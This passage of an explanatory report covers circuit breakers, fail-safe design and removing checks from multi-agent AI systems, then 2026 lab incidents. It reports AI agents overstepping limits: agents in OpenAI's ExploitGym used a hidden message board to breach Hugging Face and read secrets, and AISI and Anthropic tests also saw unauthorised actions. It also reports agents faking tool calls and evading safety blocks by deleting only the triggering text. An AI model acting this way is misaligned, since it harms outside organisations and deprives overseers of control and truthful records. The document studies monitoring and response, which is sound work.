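Cloudflare (2026) announced on 1 May that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. Most of its own configuration changes now go out in stages. A system called Snapstone monitors each stage and reverses the change automatically if something goes wrong. Some services also run as separate copies for different groups of customers, and updates reach customers on the free plan first.

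If a server can't read a new file, it should now keep using the last good one. If it can't do that either, it fails open (lets traffic through) or closed (blocks it), depending on which the responsible team has judged better for that service. For bot detection, Cloudflare chose to fail open, which keeps websites available but admits some bots. That trade-off would be worse for a component that approves payments.

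The company also created backup ways for staff to access 18 important services during an outage. More than 200 people practised using them in a drill on 7 April. New coding rules require services to check that the systems they rely on are in the expected state, and AI reviewers flag code that might break the rules.

These changes address the causes that Cloudflare identified, but the claim that they would have prevented the outages comes from Cloudflare itself. On 20 February, before the work was complete, Cloudflare had another outage, which affected some customers who bring their own internet addresses. Counting outages won't quickly show whether the changes work. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that independent failures often cluster by chance, so two close together don't show that a network has become less reliable. A quiet period is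 also weak evidence of improvement. If large outages happen at random twice a year on average, six months will pass without one 37% of the time.

### How a circuit breaker disconnects a failing component

A kill switch usually needs a person to use it. A circuit breaker is a program that stops calls to a failing component automatically and later checks whether the component has recovered. It sits between the component and whatever calls it. Microsoft's *circuit breaker* guidance describes three states:

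- Closed: calls go through, and the breaker counts recent failures.
- Open: the breaker refuses calls at once, without contacting the component.
- Half-open: after a set time, the breaker lets a trial call through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes, and if it fails, the breaker opens again.

The names come from electrical circuits, where current flows when the circuit is closed.

Suppose the refund agent calls its policy search once every 90 seconds, and the orchestrator times out any search that takes longer than ten seconds. The shop sets the breaker to open after five failures within ten minutes and to stay open for five minutes. The search stops responding just before 14:00.

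| Time | State | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 to 14:06 | Closed | Five searches fail, and each customer waits ten seconds for nothing |
| 14:06 | Opens | The breaker has counted its fifth failure |
| 14:07 to 14:11 | Open | Three searches get an immediate refusal, and the orchestrator sends those refunds to staff |
| 14:12 | Half-open | One search goes through as a trial |
| After the trial | Closed or open | A success restores normal service, while a failure starts another five-minute wait |

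The breaker spares customers the wait and gives the search service a chance to recover without extra calls. It does not repair the search, and the shop has to separately program what should happen to the refunds.

The settings have to suit the amount of traffic. One set of options listed in Microsoft (2025) allows the breaker to open only if there have been at least 100 calls in 30 seconds. The shop makes one call every 90 seconds, so a breaker with those settings would never open, even if every search failed. But a breaker that opened after a single failure would often interrupt a healthy service.

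AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* recommends letting administrators force a breaker open or closed, so one control can serve as both a breaker and a kill switch. It also recommends logging the calls that fail because the breaker is open. Without those entries, an investigator might think the agent never tried to look up the policy.

### Slow answers and wrong answers that count as successes

A breaker responds only to what it counts as a failure. The sample code in *Circuit Breaker*, an article on the technique, counts only calls that exceed the time limit. If the limit is ten seconds and the policy search takes nine every time, the breaker will record every search as a success. A refund that needs four model calls of nine seconds each will keep the customer waiting for 36 seconds, and the breaker will record no failures.

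Wrong answers are harder to catch. By default, the Java circuit breaker described in SmallRye's *Circuit Breaker* counts exceptions, which are errors that interrupt a program. A model that approves a refund under an outdated 90-day policy raises no exception. Similarly, the exchanges carried out millions of orders from Knight's router normally, so a breaker that counted rejected orders would probably have stayed closed.

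Some breakers let the operator define other kinds of failure. The shop could count as failures any search that takes more than three seconds, any refund larger than the price of the order, and any answer based on an expired policy page. It could also run a test question through the search every ten minutes and count any answer other than the correct "30 days" as a failure. This test would catch the outdated page but not mistakes about rules it doesn't cover.

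If the model gets 3% of refunds wrong and the breaker opens at 10%, the breaker will stay closed even with a perfect detector. The shop would do better to hold each suspicious refund for a person to check, and to use the breaker for faults that affect many refunds at once.

### Testing a disconnection before an emergency

Cloudflare had a working kill switch, a written procedure and experience of using it, but had never tried the switch on that type of rule. An operator should therefore practise disconnecting every type of component, including those that seem unimportant. For the refund agent, this means switching off each part in a test copy, sending through a range of ordinary requests and checking that the rest of the system still works. The copy has to run the same versions as the live system, because a test on Cloudflare's newer proxy alone would have passed.

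Before each test, the shop should write down what the orchestrator will receive in place of the missing part.

| Part switched off | What the orchestrator should receive | Dangerous substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Policy search | The last good copy of the policy with its date, or "unavailable" | An empty result, which the model may fill with an invented rule |
| Fraud check | "Not checked", with no risk score | A score of 0, which looks like a very safe refund |
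| Payment tool | "Not sent, waiting for staff" | "Success", after which the model promises the money |
| Memory | "Notes unavailable" | "No earlier notes", which makes a regular customer look new |
| Model | A fixed message for the customer and a place in the staff queue | An error that makes the orchestrator try again without end |

The next step is to disconnect the part for a small share of live requests. A 5% share of the shop's 400 daily refunds is 20 a day, which would immediately expose a fault that affects every refund. If the fault affects only one refund in 50, the shop has a 33% chance of seeing it on the first day and would need about a week to have a 95% chance. The share should also include every version of the software and the less common kinds of request. Knight's staged installation covered seven servers but probably no live orders of the kind that later triggered the failure.

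The operator also needs a way to reconnect the part that doesn't depend on anything the disconnection might break. If staff log in through the same orchestrator they are about to change, they could lock themselves out. Before they return to an older version, they should check that it can handle today's requests. That check would have exposed the danger at Knight. Reconnecting can also overload a system. After Cloudflare restored the good file in November, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its dashboard for most of an hour. If the shop has 340 refunds waiting, it should release them a few at a time.

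### When to skip the gradual rollout

Disconnecting a faulty component gradually limits the damage from a mistake but leaves the component running longer. Cloudflare calls the speed of its configuration system "a feature" because it lets the company respond quickly to attacks, but concedes that changes rarely need to be almost instant. Surfing Complexity says more generally that engineers have to weigh the risk of acting against the risk of waiting. The blog strongly favours kill switches, but warns that every safety feature adds complexity and can therefore fail in new ways.

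A rough calculation can help with the choice. Suppose the refund agent starts paying out wrong refunds, and the shop estimates a 2% chance that switching off the payment tool will bring down its whole website, at a cost of £25,000. Disconnecting the tool instantly has an expected cost of £500. If the shop instead disconnects it evenly over 20 minutes, it avoids most of that risk but pays the equivalent of ten minutes of wrong refunds. The two options cost the same when the agent is losing £50 a minute. If it is losing more than that, the shop should disconnect the tool at once.

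By this reasoning, Knight should have cut its router off from the market immediately, since it was losing millions of dollars a minute. Cloudflare had much less reason to hurry on 5 December. Its testing tool wasn't harming customers, and the engineers were rolling out the protection they were working on gradually. Switching the tool off on a small group of servers for even a few minutes might have revealed the error.

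Practice makes a fast disconnection safer. If tests reduce the chance of bringing down the website from 2% to 0.2%, the break-even point falls from £50 a minute to £5 a minute, and the shop can justify an instant disconnection in many more emergencies. The 2% and the £25,000 are guesses, though, and an operator who has never tested the switch has little basis for them.

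## Removing an agent or a check from a group: experiments and a worked calculation

An operator choosing between a fast and a gradual disconnection has to estimate what the remaining parts will do. When several agents work together, that depends partly on which agents receive each other's messages. Experiments offer some guidance, but many made an agent faulty instead of removing it, and the two can have very different effects.

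### How a wrong message spreads

Most groups of agents follow one of four arrangements or a mixture of them. Suppose the order agent from the lamp example again reports £50 for a lamp that cost £25.

| Arrangement | How messages travel | What happens to the £50 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent passes its result to the next | It reaches the agents one by one, and the later ones may never see the order page |
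| Central coordinator | Workers report to one agent, which gives them their tasks | It stays with two agents until the coordinator accepts it, then can reach every worker at once |
| Independent agents | Agents work separately, and a final step joins their results | The other agents never see it, but it goes into the final result unchecked |
| Mutual discussion | Every agent reads every other agent's messages | Everyone sees it after one round and can object, but each repetition makes it look better supported |

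*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how an error spreads between agents in six widely used agent frameworks. The researchers gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, then counted how many agents relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually relied on the notice, even in some groups that included a reviewer.

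In the two frameworks with a coordinator, the infection rate was 100% when the false claim started with the coordinator. When it started with a worker, the rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. An operator who finds a faulty worker can therefore often contain the error by disconnecting that worker from the coordinator, if the coordinator hasn't already accepted the claim.

Xie and colleagues also fitted a formula to the spread. If k of the agents that an agent listens to have adopted a claim, the chance that it adopts the claim in the next round is:

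1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

β is the chance that one message convinces an agent. For groups with mutual discussion, the fitted β was 0.37, so an agent with one convinced colleague has a 37% chance of adopting the claim. With two the chance is 60%, and with three it is 75%. Agents then abandoned the claim at a fitted rate of only 2.5% per round.

From this, the researchers derive a warning sign. An error tends to grow if β multiplied by the network's spectral radius, a measure of how strongly its links feed back into one another, exceeds the rate at which agents abandon the claim. In a discussion among five agents, the radius is 4, so the product is 1.48, compared with an abandonment rate of 0.025. A one-way chain has no feedback and a radius of zero, yet an error can still pass from each agent to the next. A low product therefore doesn't prove that a network is safe, and Xie and colleagues themselves call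 the warning sign a heuristic.

### Making one agent faulty

A faulty fraud check returns "allow" for a refund it should have stopped, and the orchestrator accepts the result. If the check is removed, the orchestrator gets no result and has to allow the refund (fail open), block it (fail closed) or use a fallback. A replacement, such as a member of staff, does the same job but makes different mistakes and works at a different speed.

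Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made agents faulty rather than removing them. They tested six agent systems with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on writing code, solving trick arithmetic problems, translating ambiguous sentences and judging which of two answers was better. In each system they sabotaged one agent at a time, either by rewriting its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or by altering its messages after it wrote them, corrupting a fifth of the lines or sentences by default.

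On average, scores out of 100 fell by 23.7 points in chains, 10.5 in groups with mutual discussion and 5.5 in hierarchies, where one agent directs or judges the others. The ranking was the same for both models and both methods. However, the paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchies, of 12.1% and 9.2%.

The advantage of hierarchies may come partly from duplicated work. In one of the two hierarchical systems, two agents debate a question and a third judges, so when one debater is sabotaged, a working agent is still answering the same question. In the chains, the researchers sabotaged the agent that wrote the code, and the later agents had to work from its code.

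Sabotage occasionally improved the results. In one programming task, a second agent noticed the planted error and asked for a correction, and the first agent fixed both that error and an older bug.

Huang and colleagues also added an inspector, an agent that checks and corrects every message. The table shows its effect on a chain of three programming agents. They sabotaged the chain by rewriting the coder's instructions.

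| | Without inspector | With inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Working coder | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| Faulty coder | 43.3 | 74.4 |

The inspector added only 0.2 points when the coder worked properly, but 31.1 points when it didn't. Anyone who tested removing the inspector only while the coder worked properly would have concluded that the inspector was useless. A removal test should therefore include planted errors as well as normal requests. The models in this experiment are old, so the size of the effect may be different today, but the reason for including planted errors still holds.

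### Removing an agent or a check

Other researchers have removed components and rerun the same tasks. *RW-Post* (2026) did this with a group of agents that checks claims in social media posts. Removing the agent that searches for text reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 37.3%, because the remaining agents could not make up for the missing evidence. Removing the planning agent reduced it only to 52.7%, because the others could partly make up for the missing plan.

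*EngiAgent* (2026) reports experiments on a group of agents that solves engineering problems. Removing the verifier led to solutions that ignored constraints or used inconsistent data. Replacing the coordinator with a fixed sequence of steps also made the solutions worse, because the group could no longer send an error back to the agent able to fix it. This second test compares a flexible coordinator with a fixed sequence, so it doesn't show what happens when a group has no coordination.

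A checking step can also discard good answers. *FactCheck* (2026) describes a system that predicts what a person will do next and uses a verifier to reject physically impossible predictions. Without the verifier, the system's overall score fell, but its score on rare actions rose. The fraud check might likewise block a legitimate but unusual refund.

Average scores can also hide harm. In 3,000 trials on 20 tasks that involved failing computer services, *Incident-Arena* (2026) recorded separate verdicts for outcome and safety. Agents achieved the required outcome in 2,129 trials but failed the safety test in 990 of those. In simulated science experiments reported in *Trace-to-Architecture* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), adding one kind of memory raised the average score of the model Qwen3.5-27B from 23.1 to 29.5, but also its rate of fatal failures from 27.9% to 30.3%.

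An experiment at the Charité hospital in Berlin measured both success and serious errors. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave six agents invented patient records and asked them to document findings, prepare material for cancer meetings and update follow-up plans. Some records contained a misleading statement, such as an outside letter that named the wrong side of the body. Each agent completed 91 cases under each of three sets of safeguards, for a total of 1,638 runs.

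| Safeguards before each action | Runs with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a language-model checker | 13.2% |
| Fixed rules only | 16.7% |
| Basic permissions only | 19.4% |

From top to bottom, the table shows the effect of removing one safeguard and then the other. Removing the checker raised the rate by 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 6.3. The effect of the rules alone was less certain, because its interval included zero. The share of tasks that the agents completed correctly did not change detectably, so someone who measured only task success could have concluded that both safeguards were unnecessary.

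The safeguards also had drawbacks. With both in place, only 191 of 595 blocked actions would have caused an error. The agents could revise the other 404, but a hospital might need staff to review them. Some agents evaded a correct block by deleting only the statement that had triggered it and resubmitting the rest. The records were synthetic, so these error rates do not apply to real patients.

A check also needs a way to enforce its findings. Xie and colleagues built a layer that splits messages into single claims, checks them and blocks or returns the false ones. In its strictest setting, the layer kept a planted claim out of the final product in 94% of runs on average. In a separate test without the blocking step, it did so in 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no layer, even though it used nearly five times as much text. In the shop, the equivalent would be a fraud check that logs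 every bad refund but can't stop the orchestrator from paying it.

A safeguard can also fail by blocking so much that no usable product results. In the same study, two rival safeguards kept the claim out of 79% and 76% of final products, but only 11% and 16% of runs produced a usable product without the claim.

### Replacing a checker, or the whole group

Eminovic and colleagues also replaced the small checker, Gemma-4-31B, with the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents. Serious errors did not fall further, and the larger model blocked about half as many actions. The researchers suggest that the remaining errors came from misleading records that looked well supported, not from a weak checker. They ran this test only once, and the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a benefit of about four percentage points.

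Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared whole arrangements of agents, all with the same total budget. They ran 260 combinations of arrangement, model and task set, with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, programming, and planning in the game Minecraft. They made no agent faulty and removed none from a running group, so their results are most useful for deciding whether to replace a group with another arrangement or with a single agent.

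They define error amplification as a group's failure rate divided by that of a single agent. On average, a single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of independent agents 37.0%, so their failure rates were 53.4% and 63.0%, a ratio of 1.18. Groups with a coordinator succeeded 46.3% of the time on average, which gives a ratio of 1.01.

The paper also reports much larger figures, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for groups with a coordinator. These are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the amount of text in the traces. The 17.2 can't mean that a group fails 17 times as often as a single agent, because a single agent already fails more than half the time. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares these figures with a theorem about failure rates, but under that theorem the ratio for independent agents cannot exceed the number of agents.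 The groups in the main comparison had at most four agents, so 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates.

Kim and colleagues found that the larger figures did not reliably predict success after accounting for other factors. To estimate how many more refunds will go wrong, an operator should use the ratio of failure rates.

### The refund agent's numbers

The same kind of estimate is easy to make for a single check. If the shop receives N requests, a share e has the wrong amount and the check stops a share c of those, the number of wrong payments is:

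N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose there are 10,000 requests, 2% have the wrong amount, and the fraud check stops 95% of those. It stops 190 of the 200 wrong requests and lets 10 through. If the check is removed and the system fails open, all 200 get through, 20 times as many. Removing a check that stopped only half of them would double the number. The better a check works, the more its removal matters, but it can look unimportant while it is running because few wrong payments get through.

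If the system fails closed, it makes no wrong payments, but all 10,000 requests wait for staff. At 400 a day, these requests arrive over 25 days, but staff who can judge 60 a day would need 167 days to clear them.

A fallback could pay refunds under £20 automatically and send larger ones to staff. The result depends on the shop's circumstances, so the table uses these assumptions:

- 70% of requests are for less than £20, and wrong amounts are equally common above and below that limit.
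- The fraud check catches 95% of wrong amounts in both groups, and staff catch 90% of those they see.
- A wrong payment costs the shop £5 on average below the limit and £60 above it.

| Setup | Wrong payments | Cost of wrong payments | Requests sent to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud check working | 10 | £215 | 0 |
| Removed, failing open | 200 | £4,300 | 0 |
| Removed, failing closed, once staff have judged every request | 20 | £430 | 10,000 |
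| Removed, with the fallback | 146 | £1,060 | 3,000 |

Compared with failing open, the fallback prevents only about a quarter of the wrong payments but three-quarters of the cost. It also limits the loss from each automatic payment, since none can exceed £20.

Even with the fallback, the 3,000 larger refunds would arrive at 120 a day and staff can judge only 60, so 1,500 customers would still be waiting after 25 days. After a one-day outage, the backlog would be only 60. For longer outages, the shop could raise the limit and accept larger losses, or bring in more staff.

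The table also leaves out the retry error that the fraud check was masking. If that error affects 1% of payments, failing open would add about 100 duplicates. Customers who discover that the shop pays every claim under £20 may also make several claims.

### Components that fail together

Suppose the shop adds a second check, a model that reviews refunds and misses 10% of wrong amounts. The fraud check misses 5%. We can multiply these two rates only if the checks make their mistakes independently. In that case, 0.5% of the 200 wrong requests, or one, will get past both.

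Now suppose both checks compare the refund with the price in the order database, and that price is wrong for eight of the 200 wrong requests, so both checks miss those eight. The fraud check misses two others and the reviewer misses 12 others, but these will rarely be the same requests. About eight wrong payments therefore get past both checks instead of one.

| Checks in use | Wrong payments if mistakes are independent | Wrong payments with the shared price error |
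|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 8 |
| Fraud check only | 10 | 10 |
| Reviewer only | 20 | 20 |
| Neither | 200 | 200 |

Multiplying therefore makes the pair look eight times as safe as it is and exaggerates what either check adds to the other. Removing the reviewer would increase wrong payments from one to 10 if the checks failed independently, but with the shared error, it increases them only from eight to 10. The shop would gain more from a reviewer that checks the price against the customer's card payment than from a better model that reads the same database.

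Two checks that use the same model can fail together because both may misread the same sentence. Using different models may not prevent this. In the radiology experiment with basic permissions only, all six agents made a serious error in three of the 48 scenarios, and none did in 21. If the agents' errors had been spread randomly across the scenarios, fewer than ten scenarios would have been free of serious errors, and the chance that all six agents would fail this way in even one scenario would have been at most about 10%. Some records were evidently hard for every model. More than half of the erroneous statements in the misleading cases cited the misleading document.

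Discussion between agents doesn't necessarily solve this. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that groups of large models reach near-total agreement with almost no correction of errors, while small models keep more independence. The formula from Xie and colleagues also treats each message as a separate attempt to persuade. But if three agents repeat a price they all took from the order agent, the group has only one piece of evidence.

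The shop can measure the overlap directly by sending 200 requests with known errors through both checks in a test copy and counting how many get past both. If eight get through when multiplying the two checks' miss rates gives an expected count of one, the checks probably share a cause of failure. The planted errors should include faults in the data as well as in the model's requests, or the test won't expose a shared database problem.

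### When a smaller group works as well or better

Kim and colleagues found that a single agent often did as well as a group in fewer turns, so the experiments above don't necessarily mean that every agent is worth keeping. Groups with a coordinator took 27.7 turns on average and succeeded 46.3% of the time, while single agents took 7.2 turns and succeeded 46.6% of the time. In the Minecraft planning tasks, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make one item, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check materials that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

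The result was the opposite in financial analysis, where a coordinator raised success from 34.9% to 63.1% because agents could study regulation, company filings and operations separately before combining their findings. Kim and colleagues suggest that groups tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the statistical pattern became less certain when they allowed for results from the same task set being related, and because discussion helped slightly in office tasks even though a single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

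These results don't show that removing a check is safe. The comparison measured whether agents completed their tasks, and an agent can complete a task while causing harm. It also included no deliberately faulty agents, so it could not show the benefit of an inspector that helps mainly when another agent fails.

Agents that independently answer the same question can back each other up. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that agents that handle different parts of a task don't provide this backup. If the shop's order agent fails, for example, the courier agent can't supply the missing price.

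Suppose three agents each decide whether a refund is valid, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the shop follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, so keeping only one agent would more than triple the errors. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, and the shop can remove two agents and save two-thirds of the cost without making more errors. Before removing them, it should check that the remaining system can still block a payment and keep the evidence of a fault.

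## Stopping tool use while other work continues: the AI laboratories in 2026

AI laboratories often test thousands of agents at once, and agents that are supposed to work separately may still share services and credentials. In several tests in 2026, agents reached outside systems without authorisation. The laboratories mostly responded by pausing a model, a kind of training or the use of tools while other work continued.

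The largest incident happened while OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, but many began exchanging messages. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report this count in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which they carried out for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, with help from Redwood Research.

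### Who noticed the attack, and when

In an August technical report, OpenAI described what its staff had noticed. Most of the warning signs appeared in a shared internal package service from which the agents installed software.

| Date | What people or monitoring tools noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes none |
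| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the crash of the package service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, saved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring flagged an intrusion | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
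| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of OpenAI's internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials | OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers |

On 27 June, staff correctly identified the test and the improvised message board but advised that there was no need to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or its importance in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

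Even on 19 July, the response took hours. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from an internal store of passwords and keys. OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37.

OpenAI now has a stricter rule, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff would have paused the tests on 19 July by about 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets. The rule would also have changed the decision on 27 June if the scan had counted as a critical breach, because that alert was real.

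### Matching the two companies' records

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion by combining several security signals. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters rejected the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

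These records showed what the attackers had done, but on 16 July Hugging Face still did not know which model they were using. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, based on the agents' logs on an outside computing service.

While investigating the alert of 19 July, OpenAI staff found an outside storage account that the agents had used, and copied the files in it before removing them. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, so on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and its own investigation had found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package service. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI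 realised that the two incidents were the same.

OpenAI's responsibility is one of the best-supported facts because two companies held matching records. If OpenAI had deleted the stored files without copying them, making the connection might have taken longer. The companies might also have found the match three days earlier if they had compared addresses and credentials when OpenAI first wrote on 17 July, although Hugging Face may not have had all the details by then.

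### Why one agent's record did not show the group

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. Each agent's transcript (the record of its run, including its written reasoning) contained only what that agent did and read.

Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. In a single transcript, this could look like an agent accidentally breaking its own test. To understand it, an investigator would need to know which agent had asked for the experiment and which agents had used the result. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received tasks from the same coordinating agent, directly or through other agents.

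Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the group's activity by matching messages on the board with the agents that wrote and read them. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They also traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded from it that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. But many transcripts had gaps, so they probably had only a little over 90% of what those agents did there.

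The choice of transcripts also affected what they could learn. OpenAI first gave them about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They assumed that "PHASEONE" on the board referred to a phase of a joint project. On their third visit, they received a much fuller set and learned that it was the name of an agent.

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, also contained tool calls that an agent had faked. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler fakes. This is another reason to compare an agent's log with a record kept by the service it used, as in the case of Microsoft Copilot.

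The investigators could not have read all this material in their six days at OpenAI, because many transcripts contained millions of tokens. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of these agents left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. They saw no sign that the model had lied about the evidence, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

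### Monitoring what the agents share

An operator can detect a group by monitoring the services its members share. More than 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours of its first message. An alert based only on the number of agents using a folder would probably have caused many false alarms, since a package service is meant for sharing.

The folder's contents were a much clearer sign. It held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. In the investigators' initial inspection, less than 5% of the remaining entries looked like ordinary use of the package service. A program that compared new entries with a list of real packages might have detected this without reading any agent's reasoning.

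No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. An operator with limited staff could start by monitoring agents stuck on tasks that may be impossible.

OpenAI has instead expanded a system in which another model monitors agents' reasoning, tool use and sequences of actions. Checking a sequence of actions can reveal a problem that no single action shows, but it doesn't necessarily connect the actions of separate agents. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol undergoes reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) or evaluations that involve tools. The monitoring adds about 20% to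 the computing needed to run the models it covers.

OpenAI claims that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Only OpenAI can check this, and it made the claim after it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and no one did on 27 June.

The accounts of the May warning, the decision of 27 June and the events of 19 July come mainly from OpenAI, and the outside investigation does not settle them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a review of only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues describe a slightly longer period, from 26 June, but nearly all their evidence dates from 7 July onwards. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

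OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though the investigators stated that, apart from what they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* called the terms too restrictive and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have.

### How long discovery took elsewhere

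The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July. It found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

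AISI began investigating within an hour, according to Cyber Daily. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI ended the tests, quarantined the systems they ran on and, later that day, disabled access to the models for all users. However, the activity had begun on 25 July, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026).

| Incident | Start | Next known event | Time between them |
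|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | 25 July | AISI noticed on 28 July | About three days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | Nine days, including four after Hugging Face's disclosure |
| Australian Medicare portal | Access on 18 June | Notification on 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Tests dating back to April | Public disclosure on 30 July | At least three months for the earliest tests |

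These intervals measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the organisations. In the Medicare case, the 84 days could include time spent investigating or deciding whom to tell, and they don't show when anyone first noticed the access. But during that time, nobody could act to protect the portal's users until they knew about the access.

In July 2026, Anadolu Agency published "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests". The tests, which involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, were misconfigured. Some were already months old, so any later review would have depended on records kept since April.

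### What each pause stopped

Several of the laboratories' pauses overlapped, so their announcements are easy to confuse. The table lists them separately. Entries marked "presumably" are inferences from the wording of the announcements.

| Company and time | What stopped | What continued | Condition for restarting | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reported 20 July | Internal use of a model trained for long tasks | Presumably, use of other models | New evaluations, better alignment and monitoring of action sequences | Model back in internal use |
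| OpenAI, after the July attack | Advanced models in research clusters, if they could run code or use tools | Presumably, runs that only produced text | Approval of each workload, with tighter limits and monitoring | Restarting case by case |
| OpenAI, by 25 July | All training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it | Presumably, other model families | None published | Locked in restricted storage as of August |
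| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Stronger security and wider monitoring | Ended, and the largest planned run began on 28 August |
| Anthropic, reported 31 August | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Presumably, less risky training | Unclear | Training pause lasted several weeks; status of the evaluations unclear |
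| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools | Presumably, work without tools and work on less capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | In force in late September |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the first pause began because the model failed in ways the company's tests had not caught. One advantage of stopping early was that OpenAI could use the failures to build new tests before restoring access.

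The research model was harder to shut down completely. Staff reported by 23 July that all work with its model family had stopped, but on 29 July they found and shut down another saved version that had been receiving little traffic. After ordering a pause, an operator should therefore check for remaining activity.

Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company's explanation of the August pause, which covered only models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Its September post, "Path to Astra", gives the date that run restarted.

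Anthropic described its own pauses in an August post, "Improving our alignment and security efforts".

The Press Trust of India reported in September 2026, in "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs", that OpenAI would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". Inference means running a model. The wording seems to allow training without tools, although some headlines described it as a pause of training.

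Reports also differ on what caused that pause. The Press Trust of India traces it to an agent that contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. The Associated Press report "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites..." connects it with agents that probed US government websites during the summer. Both incidents could have influenced the decision.

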